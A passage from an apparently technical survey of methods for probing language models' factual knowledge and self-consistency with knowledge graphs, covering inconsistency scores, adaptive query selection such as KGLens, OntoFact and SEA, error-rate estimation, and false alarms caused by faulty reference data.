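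In multiple-choice questions, the wrong options matter as much as the question. HalluHunter takes them from other triples with the same relation, so the wrong answers to a question about Donald Trump's children are the children of other well-known people. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check every generated question against five criteria: it must be grammatical, be on topic, have exactly one correct option, have no overlapping options, and have an answer that follows from the source text. A model can still answer a well-made question by elimination, so a correct choice is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct open answer. Oh and colleagues added "none of the above" as an option, sometimes as the correct one, and scores tended to fall as they used it more.

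Questions can also join several links, as in "Where was Michelle Obama's spouse educated?" In HalluHunter's tests, accuracy dropped sharply between one link and two, then more slowly up to four. To show that a wrong answer is a contradiction, the tester has to ask about each link separately and find that the model affirms them all, because otherwise the model may not know who the spouse is. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bishwamittra Ghosh and colleagues (not the Ghosh who audited the GPT-4.1 graph) that built three test sets from knowledge graphs and found that models had poor logical consistency on complex queries. Fine-tuning the models on questions accompanied by facts from the graph improved their consistency.

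Asking a model for a reason can reveal failures that its yes/no answer doesn't show. Oh and colleagues used databases in which some fields determine another. For example, the year 2001, the star Emma Watson and the director Chris Columbus together pick out the first Harry Potter film, so a model that confirms such a film exists should be able to name it. A program can check the reason by searching the reply for the expected name. In a hand check of 500 replies per model, this search was correct more than 95% of the time on average. On books, GPT-3.5 gave the right yes/no answer to 77% of the basic questions, but only 12% of its replies were both right and backed by the expected fact.

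A model's explanation can also contradict its answer. Zheng and colleagues report that a model, when asked whether the Australian dollar is the currency of Nauru, began its reply with "No" and then explained that the Australian dollar is Nauru's official currency. A program that reads only the first word will record a denial, although the model evidently had the fact. The tester should treat such a reply as a separate kind of failure and leave it out of the answer graph.

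### Scoring a whole set of answers

KonTest counts each broken rule separately, and a single bad answer can break many rules. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, propose an inconsistency score equal to the smallest number of answers that would have to change before the whole set could be true together.

Suppose the tester asks a model about the birth dates of four people. For every pair, the tester asks whether the first person was born before or after the second, and then asks again with the names swapped. With N people that makes N(N − 1) questions, so four people need 12. Suppose the model's two answers about each pair agree, and it asserts that:

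- Anna was born before Boris.
- Boris was born before Clara.
- Clara was born before Anna.
- Anna, Boris and Clara were all born before David.

If each of the first three statements is drawn as an arrow from the earlier birth to the later one, the arrows form a cycle, Anna → Boris → Clara → Anna. No set of birth dates can satisfy all three statements. Reversing any one arrow removes the cycle, and each arrow stands for two answers, so at least two answers must change.

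The score divides this number by N(N − 1)/2, which is half the number of questions:

score = (fewest answers that must change) / (N(N − 1)/2) = 2/6 ≈ 33%

Half is the right maximum because, for any order of the people, either that order or its reverse agrees with at least half of the answers. A model that answered "before" to every question would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%, so asking each question in both directions catches constant answers, which KonTest's checks miss. Like any consistency check, though, the score can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. A model that put all four people in exactly the wrong order would score zero.

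Finding the smallest number of changes is easy for four people but impractical for large sets. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the people by how many arrows point at each of them and count the answers that disagree with the ranking. In the example, Anna, Boris and Clara tie. If the program ranked them Anna, Clara, Boris, two arrows would point the wrong way instead of one, and the score would double to 67%. The published scores are thus upper limits on the true scores. A second method, which gives each item a position on a line and adjusts the positions to fit the answers, produced very similar scores (overall correlation 0.98).

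The researchers tested 12 models on 20 artworks, 20 older historical figures, 20 recent ones, and the positions of the US states. They prompted the models to reason step by step before each answer. The table gives the inconsistency scores in percent.

| Model | Artworks, by release date | Older figures, by birth | Recent figures, by birth | US states, east–west | US states, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
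| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 88.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 20.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.8 | 55.8 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
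| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 89.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.0 | 67.4 | 64.2 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 61.1 | 49.6 | 58.4 | 35.7 |

The best models were nearly consistent about recent figures and US states, but less consistent about obscure medieval writers. DeepSeek-R1's 3.7% on artworks corresponds to 7 answers out of 380. Scores of 60% or more are fairly close to what random answers would produce. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the best current ones may well do better.

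A model can get a high score even when it has the facts. Many models made mistakes about east and west because American longitudes are negative, and they misjudged which of, say, −82 and −91 is further east. Lin and colleagues also found that some models used different dates for the same event in different replies, some preferred "before" to "after", and others reasoned correctly about B and A but failed to reverse the answer when the question was about A and B. One of these problems might explain why Qwen3-235B did badly on states but made few mistakes in a family-tree puzzle that supplied the facts in the prompt. A tester who sees a high score should read some of the replies before concluding that the model's knowledge is muddled.

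The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the dates and coordinates themselves. Its accuracy on the positions of US states rose by 69 percentage points, to 96%, but its inconsistency score on comparisons between states barely changed. This fits Chang and colleagues' argument that a model can learn a fact without learning its consequences. A developer who corrects individual facts should therefore rerun the comparison questions afterwards.

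The score's main drawback is its cost. Twenty people take 380 questions, and a thousand would take 999,000.

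## Choosing which facts to ask about on a limited budget

A program with a template for every relation can write far more questions than a tester can ask on a limited budget. The basketball graph in KGLens is small, with 2,689 testable links, but eight passes over it take about 22,500 requests. Repeated passes are needed because a model may give different answers to the same question. Most methods for reducing the number of queries assume that a model which gets one fact wrong is more likely to get nearby facts wrong too.

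### Whether failures cluster

Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption directly. Homophily is the tendency of linked things to resemble each other. The researchers turned triples from five graphs into statements and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each statement was true. An entity's score is the share of its triples that the model accepted, and its homophily is

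H = 1 − (average difference between the entity's score and its neighbours' scores)

If a model accepts 80% of the triples about Chile, and 70% and 60% of those about two neighbours, the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15, so H is 0.85. Most entities had an H of around 0.8. Neighbours also had more similar acceptance rates than entities picked at random from the same graph.

The comparison with random entities probably exaggerates the clustering. Two neighbours always share at least one triple, the one that links them, and the model's answer to it counts towards both scores. Suppose every entity has two triples and the model accepts or rejects each one at random with equal probability. Neighbours would then have an average H of 0.75 and random pairs 0.625, even though there is no clustering. The distortion is smaller when entities have more triples. But *A Graph Perspective to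 Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same graphs, found that scores were concentrated at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that many entities had only one or two. Leaving the shared triple out of both scores would remove the problem.

Fame may explain some of the rest. The earlier paper also found that models answer more accurately about entities with many links, probably because training text mentions them more often. If famous entities tend to link to each other, their scores will be similar for that reason alone. A tester could still use this pattern, but counting links takes less work than tracking failures.

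The most important question for a tester is whether some answers predict others. Sahu and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, picking 4,000 triples from each graph. They chose a fifth of these at random, asked the model about them, and trained a program to predict from the graph which other entities the model knew little about. Triples about those entities made up the other four-fifths. On average, the model failed to recognise 61.2% of the 4,000, compared with 54.4% when the whole set was random. A fifth of the set was random either way, so the gain on the other four-fifths was about 8.5 percentage points. Failures therefore seem to cluster, but in this experiment the predicted triples yielded only about 16% more failures per question than random ones.

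### How KGLens chooses links

KGLens keeps a running estimate of how likely the model is to fail on each link. Zheng and colleagues based KGLens on Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for problems like choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler with a limited number of plays has to divide them between the machine that looks best and the ones that might turn out better.

The estimate for each link is a Beta distribution, a curve over all the possible failure rates from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, work as counts of failures and successes. The mean is α/(α + β), and the curve gets narrower as the counts grow. The procedure is:

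1. Give every link the distribution Beta(1,1). This curve is flat, so every failure rate is equally plausible before any questions.
2. Draw a random failure rate from each link's curve and ask about the links with the highest draws. The main experiments used 64 links per round.
3. Add 1 to a link's α if the model answered wrongly, or 1 to its β if it answered correctly.
4. Add to α the number of adjacent links that the model got wrong, and to β the number it got right. Results pass only to links that share an entity.
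5. Repeat until the overall scores settle. The main experiments ran for 60 rounds.

The random draw in step 2 keeps the search from getting stuck on the same links. A link that nobody has asked about has a wide curve, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high enough for it to be chosen.

Suppose the model answers wrongly about "Chile, shares border with, Peru", and that it got two adjacent links wrong and one right. Then α = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and β = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the link's distribution is Beta(4,2), with a mean of 4/6, or about 67%. Without the neighbours it would be Beta(2,1), whose mean is also 67%. Here the neighbours only make the estimate look more certain, by reducing the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.18.

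Answers about adjacent links can also outweigh direct evidence, because each counts as much as an answer about the link itself. Suppose the model answers correctly about one link of a basketball team but gets 30 of 40 adjacent links wrong. The first link's estimated failure rate is then Beta(31,12), with a mean of 72%, although the model has never failed on it. This estimate is a reasonable way to decide what to ask next, but it is not a calibrated probability, so there is no reason to expect the model to fail on 72% of the links that have it.

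Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours might deserve less weight. Counting each neighbour as, say, a fifth of a direct answer would change the Chile example to Beta(2.4,1.2). Whatever weight the tester chooses, it makes sense to tally direct answers separately and use only that tally in the report.

In a simulation on the basketball graph, Zheng and colleagues asked about every link 20 times and treated the failure rates as the true ones. They measured how closely each method estimated the rates of the 200 or 600 hardest links. KGLens matched the accuracy of 4.5 exhaustive passes with 65% of the compute. That is still nearly three questions per link on average, so the method reduced the compute needed for repeated testing but did not avoid testing most of the graph. The measure favours methods that concentrate on hard links, since errors on the easy ones don't count. The reduction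 might differ on a graph with fewer connections, where each result would pass to fewer neighbours.

### OntoFact's two-level search

OntoFact groups triples of the same type and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to predict which groups a model will fail on. Shang and colleagues gave it two small neural networks, which they call agents.

The ontology agent chooses the next group to examine. Each group is a point in a space where groups with similar types and relations lie close together. The agent outputs a point in this space, and the program goes to the nearest unvisited group. The instance agent then predicts, for each triple in a sample from the group, whether the tested model will fail on it. It gains a point for a correct prediction and loses one for a mistake. After each group, both agents receive a further reward if the instance agent correctly judged whether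 the model fails on more than half of the triples. As written, the formula gives the same reward for recognising a group that the model mostly answers correctly, so it rewards finding predictable groups as well as groups where the model fails.

The search tends to explore one area for a while and then jump to another. In one run on ChatGPT, it jumped a distance of 25.8 to plant hybrids, where ChatGPT failed on 72% of the triples. It then moved only 8.8 to a group about the regions where grape varieties grow, with a failure rate of 77%.

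Shang and colleagues trained the agents on a third of each graph and had them predict the failing groups in the rest. They report an average recall of about 80%, meaning that the agents flagged four out of five failing groups, and a time saving of 35% to 63% compared with exhaustive testing, with training time included. But many of the 32 models were so weak that high recall was easy. BLOOM 3B failed every group, so a program that flagged everything would have had perfect recall. ChatGPT is a more informative case:

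| Graph | Groups that ChatGPT failed | Failing groups flagged (recall) | Flagged groups that really failed (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 51.6% | 64.2% | 80.3% |
| YAGO | 64.7% | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| BIOS (English) | 36.3% | 50.0% | 66.1% |

On YAGO, another general-purpose graph, ChatGPT refused to answer many questions about historical figures, which may be why its failures there were so easy to predict. On the biomedical graph, where a red team might care most about mistakes, the agents missed half of the failing groups.

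The search still beats picking groups at random. On DBpedia it cut the testing time from 267 hours to 110, and random testing would have found roughly 41% of the failing groups in that time. The search is harder on current models because they fail less often. If only 2% of groups fail, the third used for training contains few failures to learn from.

### SEA: searching by similarity to past errors

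Stochastic error ascent, or SEA, doesn't use a knowledge graph. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, ran it on 7.1 million Wikipedia pages containing 28.8 million paragraphs. The program follows textual similarity from one failure to the next:

1. Pick 40 paragraphs from across Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, including rewordings, for a total of 25 per paragraph. Put them to the tested model.
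3. Mark a paragraph as a "source error" if the model gets more than half of its questions wrong.
4. For each source error, find the 50 most similar paragraphs. To save time, the program compares page summaries before it compares paragraphs.
5. Choose 40 of these at random as the next batch, and repeat.

The program also records which source errors led to which later paragraphs. If the paragraphs a source error led to have an average error rate below 50%, the program stops searching from that error. Without this pruning, the search found fewer errors after the first few steps. When the researchers replaced the similarity search with random selection, the error rate barely rose.

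Twenty steps produced 20,000 questions. Writing them cost about $30 per model, while the answers cost from $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which wrote long chains of reasoning. For a cheap model, most of the money is spent on writing the questions, and reusing them saves more than asking fewer.

Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), the system that Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) describe in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. In ACD, one model invents open-ended tasks for another. The comparison counts each task the tested model failed as an error for ACD, but for SEA it counts each paragraph on which the model got most of the questions wrong. Because these units are not equivalent, the ratio is weak evidence of which method is better. The claim that SEA's cost per error is 599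 times lower has the same flaw.

The comparison with AutoBencher (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) is more meaningful. AutoBencher has one model propose topics, write questions from relevant Wikipedia articles, and test another model on them. The proposing model then uses the accuracy on each topic to suggest harder ones. With equal numbers of questions, the tested models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's. This is a difference of 8 percentage points, which Song and colleagues report as 26.7% more errors. They also report a ninefold reduction in cost per error. Since SEA found only 1.27 times as many errors per question, most of that saving must come from cheaper questions.

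AutoBencher was designed to find questions that are not only difficult but also separate strong models from weak ones and produce unexpected rankings. It keeps only topics that the user considers important, such as those with many Wikipedia page views, whereas SEA can select pages that almost nobody reads. A red team may prefer 30 failures on popular subjects to 38 on obscure ones.

SEA's results also depend on its first batch of paragraphs. If none of them becomes a source error, the search has nothing to follow. This could easily happen with a current model that rarely gets most of the questions about a paragraph wrong. The tester could lower the threshold for a source error or begin with questions that an earlier version of the model failed. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's results on the questions selected for GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o's own, but on the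 questions selected for GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between the two models was only 0.42.

### Whether graph links beat textual similarity

In experiments by Sahu and colleagues, using links as well as text descriptions of the entities to predict failures helped slightly. When their program used text alone, the model failed to recognise 57.4% of the selected triples. Adding links raised this to 61.2%. Text alone gave slightly less than half of the total gain over random selection. The results varied by graph and model, and text alone did slightly better for Llama 3 8B on one of the Wikipedia-based graphs.

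The earlier paper by Sahu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A program that predicted entity scores from text alone was 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate than one that used both text and links. A program that used only links was about as accurate as the one that used both.

These experiments don't show whether KGLens would beat SEA on the same model, because they predict how well a model knows an entity, while SEA compares whole paragraphs. Text similarity works on any collection of documents, even one with no graph, such as a company's internal manuals. But unlike relation rules, it doesn't indicate which answers must agree. A sensible approach is to use text similarity to find a weak area, then build a small graph of that area to look for contradictions.

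### Counting different failures and weighing their importance

A search that maximises the number of errors has an incentive to find the same one over and over. If a model confuses two football clubs, a program can collect dozens of failures about their players, stadiums and managers without learning anything new. *ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses this by grouping failures into modes, where each mode is a set of failures with a common cause. It divides the search between new topics and the surroundings of known failures, and suggests the score

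U = Σ min(nₖ, m)

where nₖ is the number of failures in mode k and m is a cap. With a cap of 5, a search that finds 50 failures in one mode and 4 in another scores 9. A search that finds one failure in each of 20 modes scores 20, despite finding far fewer errors. The score is only as good as the grouping, since splitting one mode into several would raise it.

Failures also differ in how much harm they could do. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, added potential harm to Thompson sampling. They tested actions rather than factual answers, using 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o booking agent on 70 airline tasks. Each task had an impact score from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. Like KGLens, the basic version gave each task a Beta(1,1) distribution and drew a failure rate from it, but it multiplied the draw by the impact score before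 choosing a task. The same method could be used for facts by scoring drug doses 5 and film release dates 1.

With 50 trials, this method collected 82% of the highest impact-weighted total possible with that many. Dividing trials equally among the tasks collected 25%. A version that also used features of each task, such as whether it involved payment, reached 86%. However, a simpler rule also reached 82%. Nine times out of ten, it chose the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, and otherwise it picked at random. The basic version clearly beat this rule only at medium budgets, with 90% against 83% at 300 trials.

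The percentages also overstate how much a tester would learn. Each repeat of a failing task counted as a new failure, and the tasks had about 12 recorded trials each, so a method could reach a high score at 50 trials by rerunning a few tasks. Repeats help measure how reliably an agent fails, but they are less useful for factual questions that a model answers the same way every time. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a task as safe merely because the method seldom selected it.

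### Estimating the overall error rate

Searching for failures produces a biased sample. Suppose a graph has 1,000 facts. The model gets 50% wrong in a difficult group of 100 and 5% wrong among the other 900, so its true error rate is 9.5%. A tester who asks 80 questions about the difficult group and 20 about the rest will find about 41 errors. Those errors are real, but reporting a 41% error rate would greatly overstate how often the model is wrong across the graph.

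KGLens's published scores have this problem. Each score is the share of examined links on which the model was usually right. The program asked only 3,840 questions, in 60 rounds of 64 links, so it examined fewer than half of the 7,844 testable links in the countries graph and the 8,704 in the films graph. It also favoured links the model seemed likely to get wrong, so the scores probably understate the models' accuracy. Each model was scored on a different selection of links, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

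In principle, weighting the answers can correct the bias. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimator that gives less weight to questions with a high chance of selection. For the m-th of M questions from a pool of N, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability that the program would pick that question at that step. If every remaining question is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. Now take the first of 100 questions from a pool of 1,000. If the program was ten times as likely as chance to pick it, its weight is about 0.19. If it was only a tenth as likely, the weight is about 9.1.

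Berrada and colleagues tested this on text classification, mostly with Llama 2 models. They used a second model to guide the choice of questions, which typically made the error in the estimate 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling. The results are weaker for models that write out their answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two versions of the weighting did no better than random sampling. The main problem is large weights, because one question that was unlikely to be chosen can count as much as nine ordinary ones. In *Generative Active Testing* (2026), the weighted estimate on a set of medical questions had an error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0017 for a simple average, even though the simple average is biased in theory.

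The weights also can't correct for how most of the searches described above choose questions, because weighting requires every question to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. SEA excludes paragraphs that don't resemble an earlier failure, and OntoFact skips triples that its agents predict the model will get right.

Liu and colleagues recommend dividing the questions into groups and sampling at random within each group. They have a smaller model answer every question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers vary. Groups with more variation get a larger share of the budget. The estimate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size. The estimate is unbiased however the tester divides the budget, provided every group gets at least one question. In tests that included GPT-5.4 models, the method needed 23% fewer questions on average than random sampling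 for the same precision. A tester with a knowledge graph could group questions by relation or entity type instead, without a second model. In the example of 1,000 facts, the weighted average is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%, the true rate.

A red team that mainly wants to find failures can take a simpler approach: use part of the budget on a random sample and the rest on the search, and report the two separately. If the true error rate is about 10%, 300 random questions will usually give an estimate within 3.4 percentage points of it. The random sample also provides starting points for the search and may reveal failures in areas the search would never reach.

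Adaptive searches also tend to select faulty questions. If the reference graph contains a wrong date, a model that gives the right one will be marked wrong every time, and KGLens will keep asking about that link and its neighbours. Berrada and colleagues had a similar problem in one test on film-review sentences, where their method did worse than random sampling. They traced the result to many incorrect labels.

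## Separating real contradictions from false alarms

Many contradictions that a program flags are false alarms, possibly including the example that Rajan and colleagues use to introduce KonTest. GPT-3.5 answered that the village of Kinawley is in Ulster and that Ulster is in Ireland, but that Kinawley is not in Ireland. The program recorded a broken chain and a gap in GPT-3.5's knowledge.

Kinawley is in County Fermanagh in Northern Ireland, which belongs to the United Kingdom. "Ireland" can mean the whole island or the independent state that covers most of it. Ulster is one of the island's four historic provinces and has nine counties, six in Northern Ireland and three in the republic. The right answers therefore depend on what "Ireland" means:

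| Question | If "Ireland" is the island | If "Ireland" is the state | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Kinawley in Ulster? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Ulster in Ireland? | Yes | Only three of its nine counties | Yes |
| Is Kinawley in Ireland? | Yes | No | No |

GPT-3.5's denial that Kinawley is in Ireland is wrong only if "Ireland" means the island rather than the state. In KonTest's graph it seems to mean the state, because Rajan and colleagues built the graph by working down from a list of countries. Their answer key was therefore probably wrong about Kinawley.

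The transitivity rule assumes that "located in" means "wholly inside". It fails if the phrase means "partly inside", because Ulster is partly in the republic but Kinawley is in the part that isn't. The rule also assumes that each name has the same meaning in every question, but GPT-3.5 may have interpreted "Ireland" as the island in one question and as the state in another.

On a strict reading, where "Ireland" means the state and "in" means "wholly inside", GPT-3.5's three answers still can't all be true. The false answer is then that Ulster is in Ireland, which KonTest counted as correct. A tester can avoid the problem by using a path that doesn't include a region split by the border, such as Kinawley through County Fermanagh and Northern Ireland to the United Kingdom. The question should also specify the village, because a civil parish of the same name extends into the republic (listed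 in the gazetteer as *Kinawley CP, Fermanagh / Cavan*).

### Causes of false alarms

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Partial containment | Ulster lies in two states | Drop a chain if its middle entity lies in two regions of the same type |
| Ambiguous name | Kinawley is a village and a parish | Put the type or the surrounding region in the question |
| Wrong or outdated triple | The graph lists a former chief executive as the current one | Confirm the fact in a second source |
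| Missing triple read as false | The graph records one of a person's two nationalities | Look for positive evidence that the other is false |
| Faulty relation rule | The rule expects a narrower type than the relation allows | Run the rule over the graph's own data |
| Badly worded question | The model's answer changes with the phrasing | Try several wordings |
| Random variation | The model answers "yes" nine times in ten | Repeat each question |

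The tester can deal with most ambiguity before asking the model anything. *FAME* (2024) describes a test set drawn from Wikidata and DBpedia that leaves out a triple if two entities share a name or if the relation has several objects for that entity. This is simple, but it throws away many usable facts. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, use a more selective guard. For each question template, their program runs other plausible readings of the question against the graph. If the answer changes, the question must state its scope or be dropped. A similar guard that tried both meanings of "Ireland" would have caught the Kinawley question.

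To check whether the wording caused a contradiction, the tester has to rephrase the questions and ask the model again. Llama 2 denied 12.9% of the true links about places under one of KonTest's wordings and 47.3% under the other. A contradiction that disappears when the tester rephrases one question is evidence of sensitivity to wording. That may matter, but the tester shouldn't report it as a conflict between facts.

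### Errors and gaps in the reference graph

Shang and colleagues cite a 2013 manual check that found nearly 5% of YAGO's triples inaccurate. For *FAME*, a hand check of 100 triples found 96 correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%.

If 5% of a graph's triples are wrong, they make up much more than 5% of the flags. Suppose a graph has 1,000 triples, of which 50 are wrong, and a model errs on 2% of the 950 true ones. That gives 19 real errors. If the model answers correctly on the other 50, the program flags those too, so 50 of its 69 flags (72%) are false alarms. This share grows as models improve. Shang and colleagues partly avoided the problem by judging triples in groups, since a few wrong triples seldom push a group past the 50% threshold, but this doesn't help a red team that reports individual failures.

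Wrong triples in the knowledge graph affect consistency tests less, because these tests compare the model's answers with each other. If the model correctly denies a wrong triple, that usually breaks the chain, so the program records no contradiction.

Errors are probably more common in some parts of a graph than in others. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026) compared about 600,000 DBpedia triples with the types required for each relation. Averaged across subject areas, 14% of the triples about 1,000 important topics contradicted the required types, compared with 20% for a longer list of 10,000 topics. One such triple gives the medieval physician Ibn al-Tilmidh's occupation as "Baghdad". But some flagged triples look reasonable. The program rejected one that names a person as the founder of LooCafe, because "founded by" requires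 an "agent" and the type hierarchy apparently doesn't classify people as agents. The percentages are therefore not rates of factual error, and the check also misses false triples whose types are correct, such as one that gives the wrong place as someone's birthplace.

Most of the remaining triples couldn't be confirmed because the graph didn't define all the necessary types. On average, only 13% of the triples about the 1,000 important topics passed outright. Andrade and colleagues also used the check as a filter. Compared with hand-labelled data, up to 98% of the triples it kept were good, and after repairs to a few relation definitions, it kept about three-quarters of the good ones. A tester with millions of triples to choose from can easily do without the other quarter.

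*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports similar problems in Wikidata, including many incorrect statements and internal contradictions, and provides queries that trace violations of disjoint-type rules to the statements causing them. Sometimes the rule is at fault. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) describes a relation called "towards", whose rule restricts its subjects to transport stops. All 64 of its subjects broke the rule. Editors had used the relation for 28 veins, to record the direction of blood flow, so the sensible repair was to widen the rule.

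### Ontologies as checkers

An ontology is a ready-made set of relation rules, so it seems a natural oracle. Orzechowski and colleagues tested this by having seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, write database queries to answer questions about UniProt, a public protein database. A program checked the queries and their results against the ontology that UniProt's curators publish.

The ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers but also 16.8% of the correct ones. Because most answers were correct, only 17.1% of the flags fell on wrong answers. Random flagging would have given 15.5%. The difference of 1.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so the ontology may have been no better than chance.

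Two annotators examined 32 false alarms from four public graphs and confirmed that every answer was correct. They agreed that 17 of the alarms came from terms that the ontology didn't declare and 11 from treating missing information as false. In UniProt, the ontology declares that one property's values are floating-point numbers, but all 139 values in the data are integers.

Some rules were much more useful than others. Rules about the types of subject and object that a relation can take flagged correct and wrong answers at similar rates. Checks on class membership alone flagged only 0.6% of the correct answers, but also only 3.1% of the wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the curators' ontology with one that a program derived from the data, 29.9% of the flags were on wrong answers. A tester should therefore run every rule over the reference graph first and repair or drop those that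 the data often violate. This won't remove every bad rule, since a rule derived from the data can reproduce the data's mistakes.

These checks also miss errors that leave the types intact. The curators' ontology caught none of the planted faults that changed only a query's meaning, such as replacing a minimum with a maximum.

The exact figures don't carry over to a test that questions a model directly, because the program was checking database queries. They also depend on how often the models are wrong. On a set of human-written questions about UniProt, where Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% correctly, the ontology's flags beat random ones by 8.7 points. Any tester who knows whether some of the answers are correct can make the same comparison with random flags, and it is worth doing before trusting a new oracle.

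### What chance alone produces

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and this can produce contradictions even if the model has no particular difficulty combining facts. Suppose a model affirms each of three linked facts 90% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it affirms the first two links and denies the third is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%

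If the model affirms each fact with probability p, the chance rate is p²(1 − p), which peaks at 14.8% when p is two-thirds. Among chains whose first two links the model affirmed, the chance rate is 1 − p, or 10% in the example.

KonTest's overall chain failure rate, 8.9% of valid tests, is less striking given this baseline. The comparison is cleanest in the music domain, because nearly every path there consists of just a song, an album and an artist. The table shows how many chains would look contradictory if each model's answers were independent and it denied all kinds of link equally often. These figures are calculated from the share of true links that each model denied under KonTest's two wordings.

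| Model | Links denied, by wording | Contradictions expected by chance | Contradictions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (7B) | 13.7% / 10.3% | 10.2% / 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.1% / 30.8% | 14.3% / 14.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.2% / 18.5% | 13.9% / 12.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52.1% / 57.5% | 12.0% / 10.4% | 9.4% |

All four models contradicted themselves less often than they would have if their answers were independent. This is plausible, since a model that has no information about a song will probably deny both that it is on the album and that it is by the artist. KonTest's results therefore give no evidence that these models combine facts worse than their patchy knowledge of single facts would predict. The individual contradictions may still be real. Rajan and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so the models would probably repeat many of their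 answers if asked again.

To report an individual contradiction, the tester needs to show that it persists. If the model in the example answers each question five more times and the tester takes the majority answer, chance produces a contradiction in only 0.8% of chains. The tester should leave out the original answers, because the program selected them for looking contradictory. Varying the wording of the questions also helps, since a model with its randomness set to zero may repeat the same answer.

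A claim about the model in general needs a comparison with what noise would produce. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) made such a comparison for seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Two of the tasks were factual and involved comparing the populations of 50 US cities and the half-lives of 50 isotopes. The models judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders. The researchers then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a model with a single ranking and random noise.

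Under a strict consistency condition, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The real answers broke this condition by more than the simulated ones, even within a single wording and order. On city populations, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B to 6.3 for OLMo 3 7B. Noise of this kind therefore doesn't explain all of the violations, although it nearly does for Qwen.

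A model that picked A over C 75% of the time would break the condition without contradicting itself, because its usual answers would all be compatible. The simulation also assumes the same amount of noise for every city, but a model's answers may well be less noisy for Chicago than for Fresno.

Pooling answers before looking for contradictions can create false ones. Suppose a model puts three births in the order Anna, Boris, Clara under one wording, Boris, Clara, Anna under another, and Clara, Anna, Boris under a third. Each order is possible, but Anna comes before Boris in two of them, Boris before Clara in two, and Clara before Anna in two. The majority answers therefore form a cycle that the model never asserted under any one wording, and the real failure is that its answers change with the wording.

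Pooling answers can also hide inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, moral choices at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders. Only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking, even loosely. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have one consistent ranking. Averaging can hide contradictions in factual answers in the same way, so testers should check for contradictions within one wording and one order before combining answers.

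Wasson and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the first word of its reply. Testers with access to these probabilities can do the same and save many queries. But this method captures the answer before the model does any reasoning, so it may not match what a user would see.

### Using a model as judge

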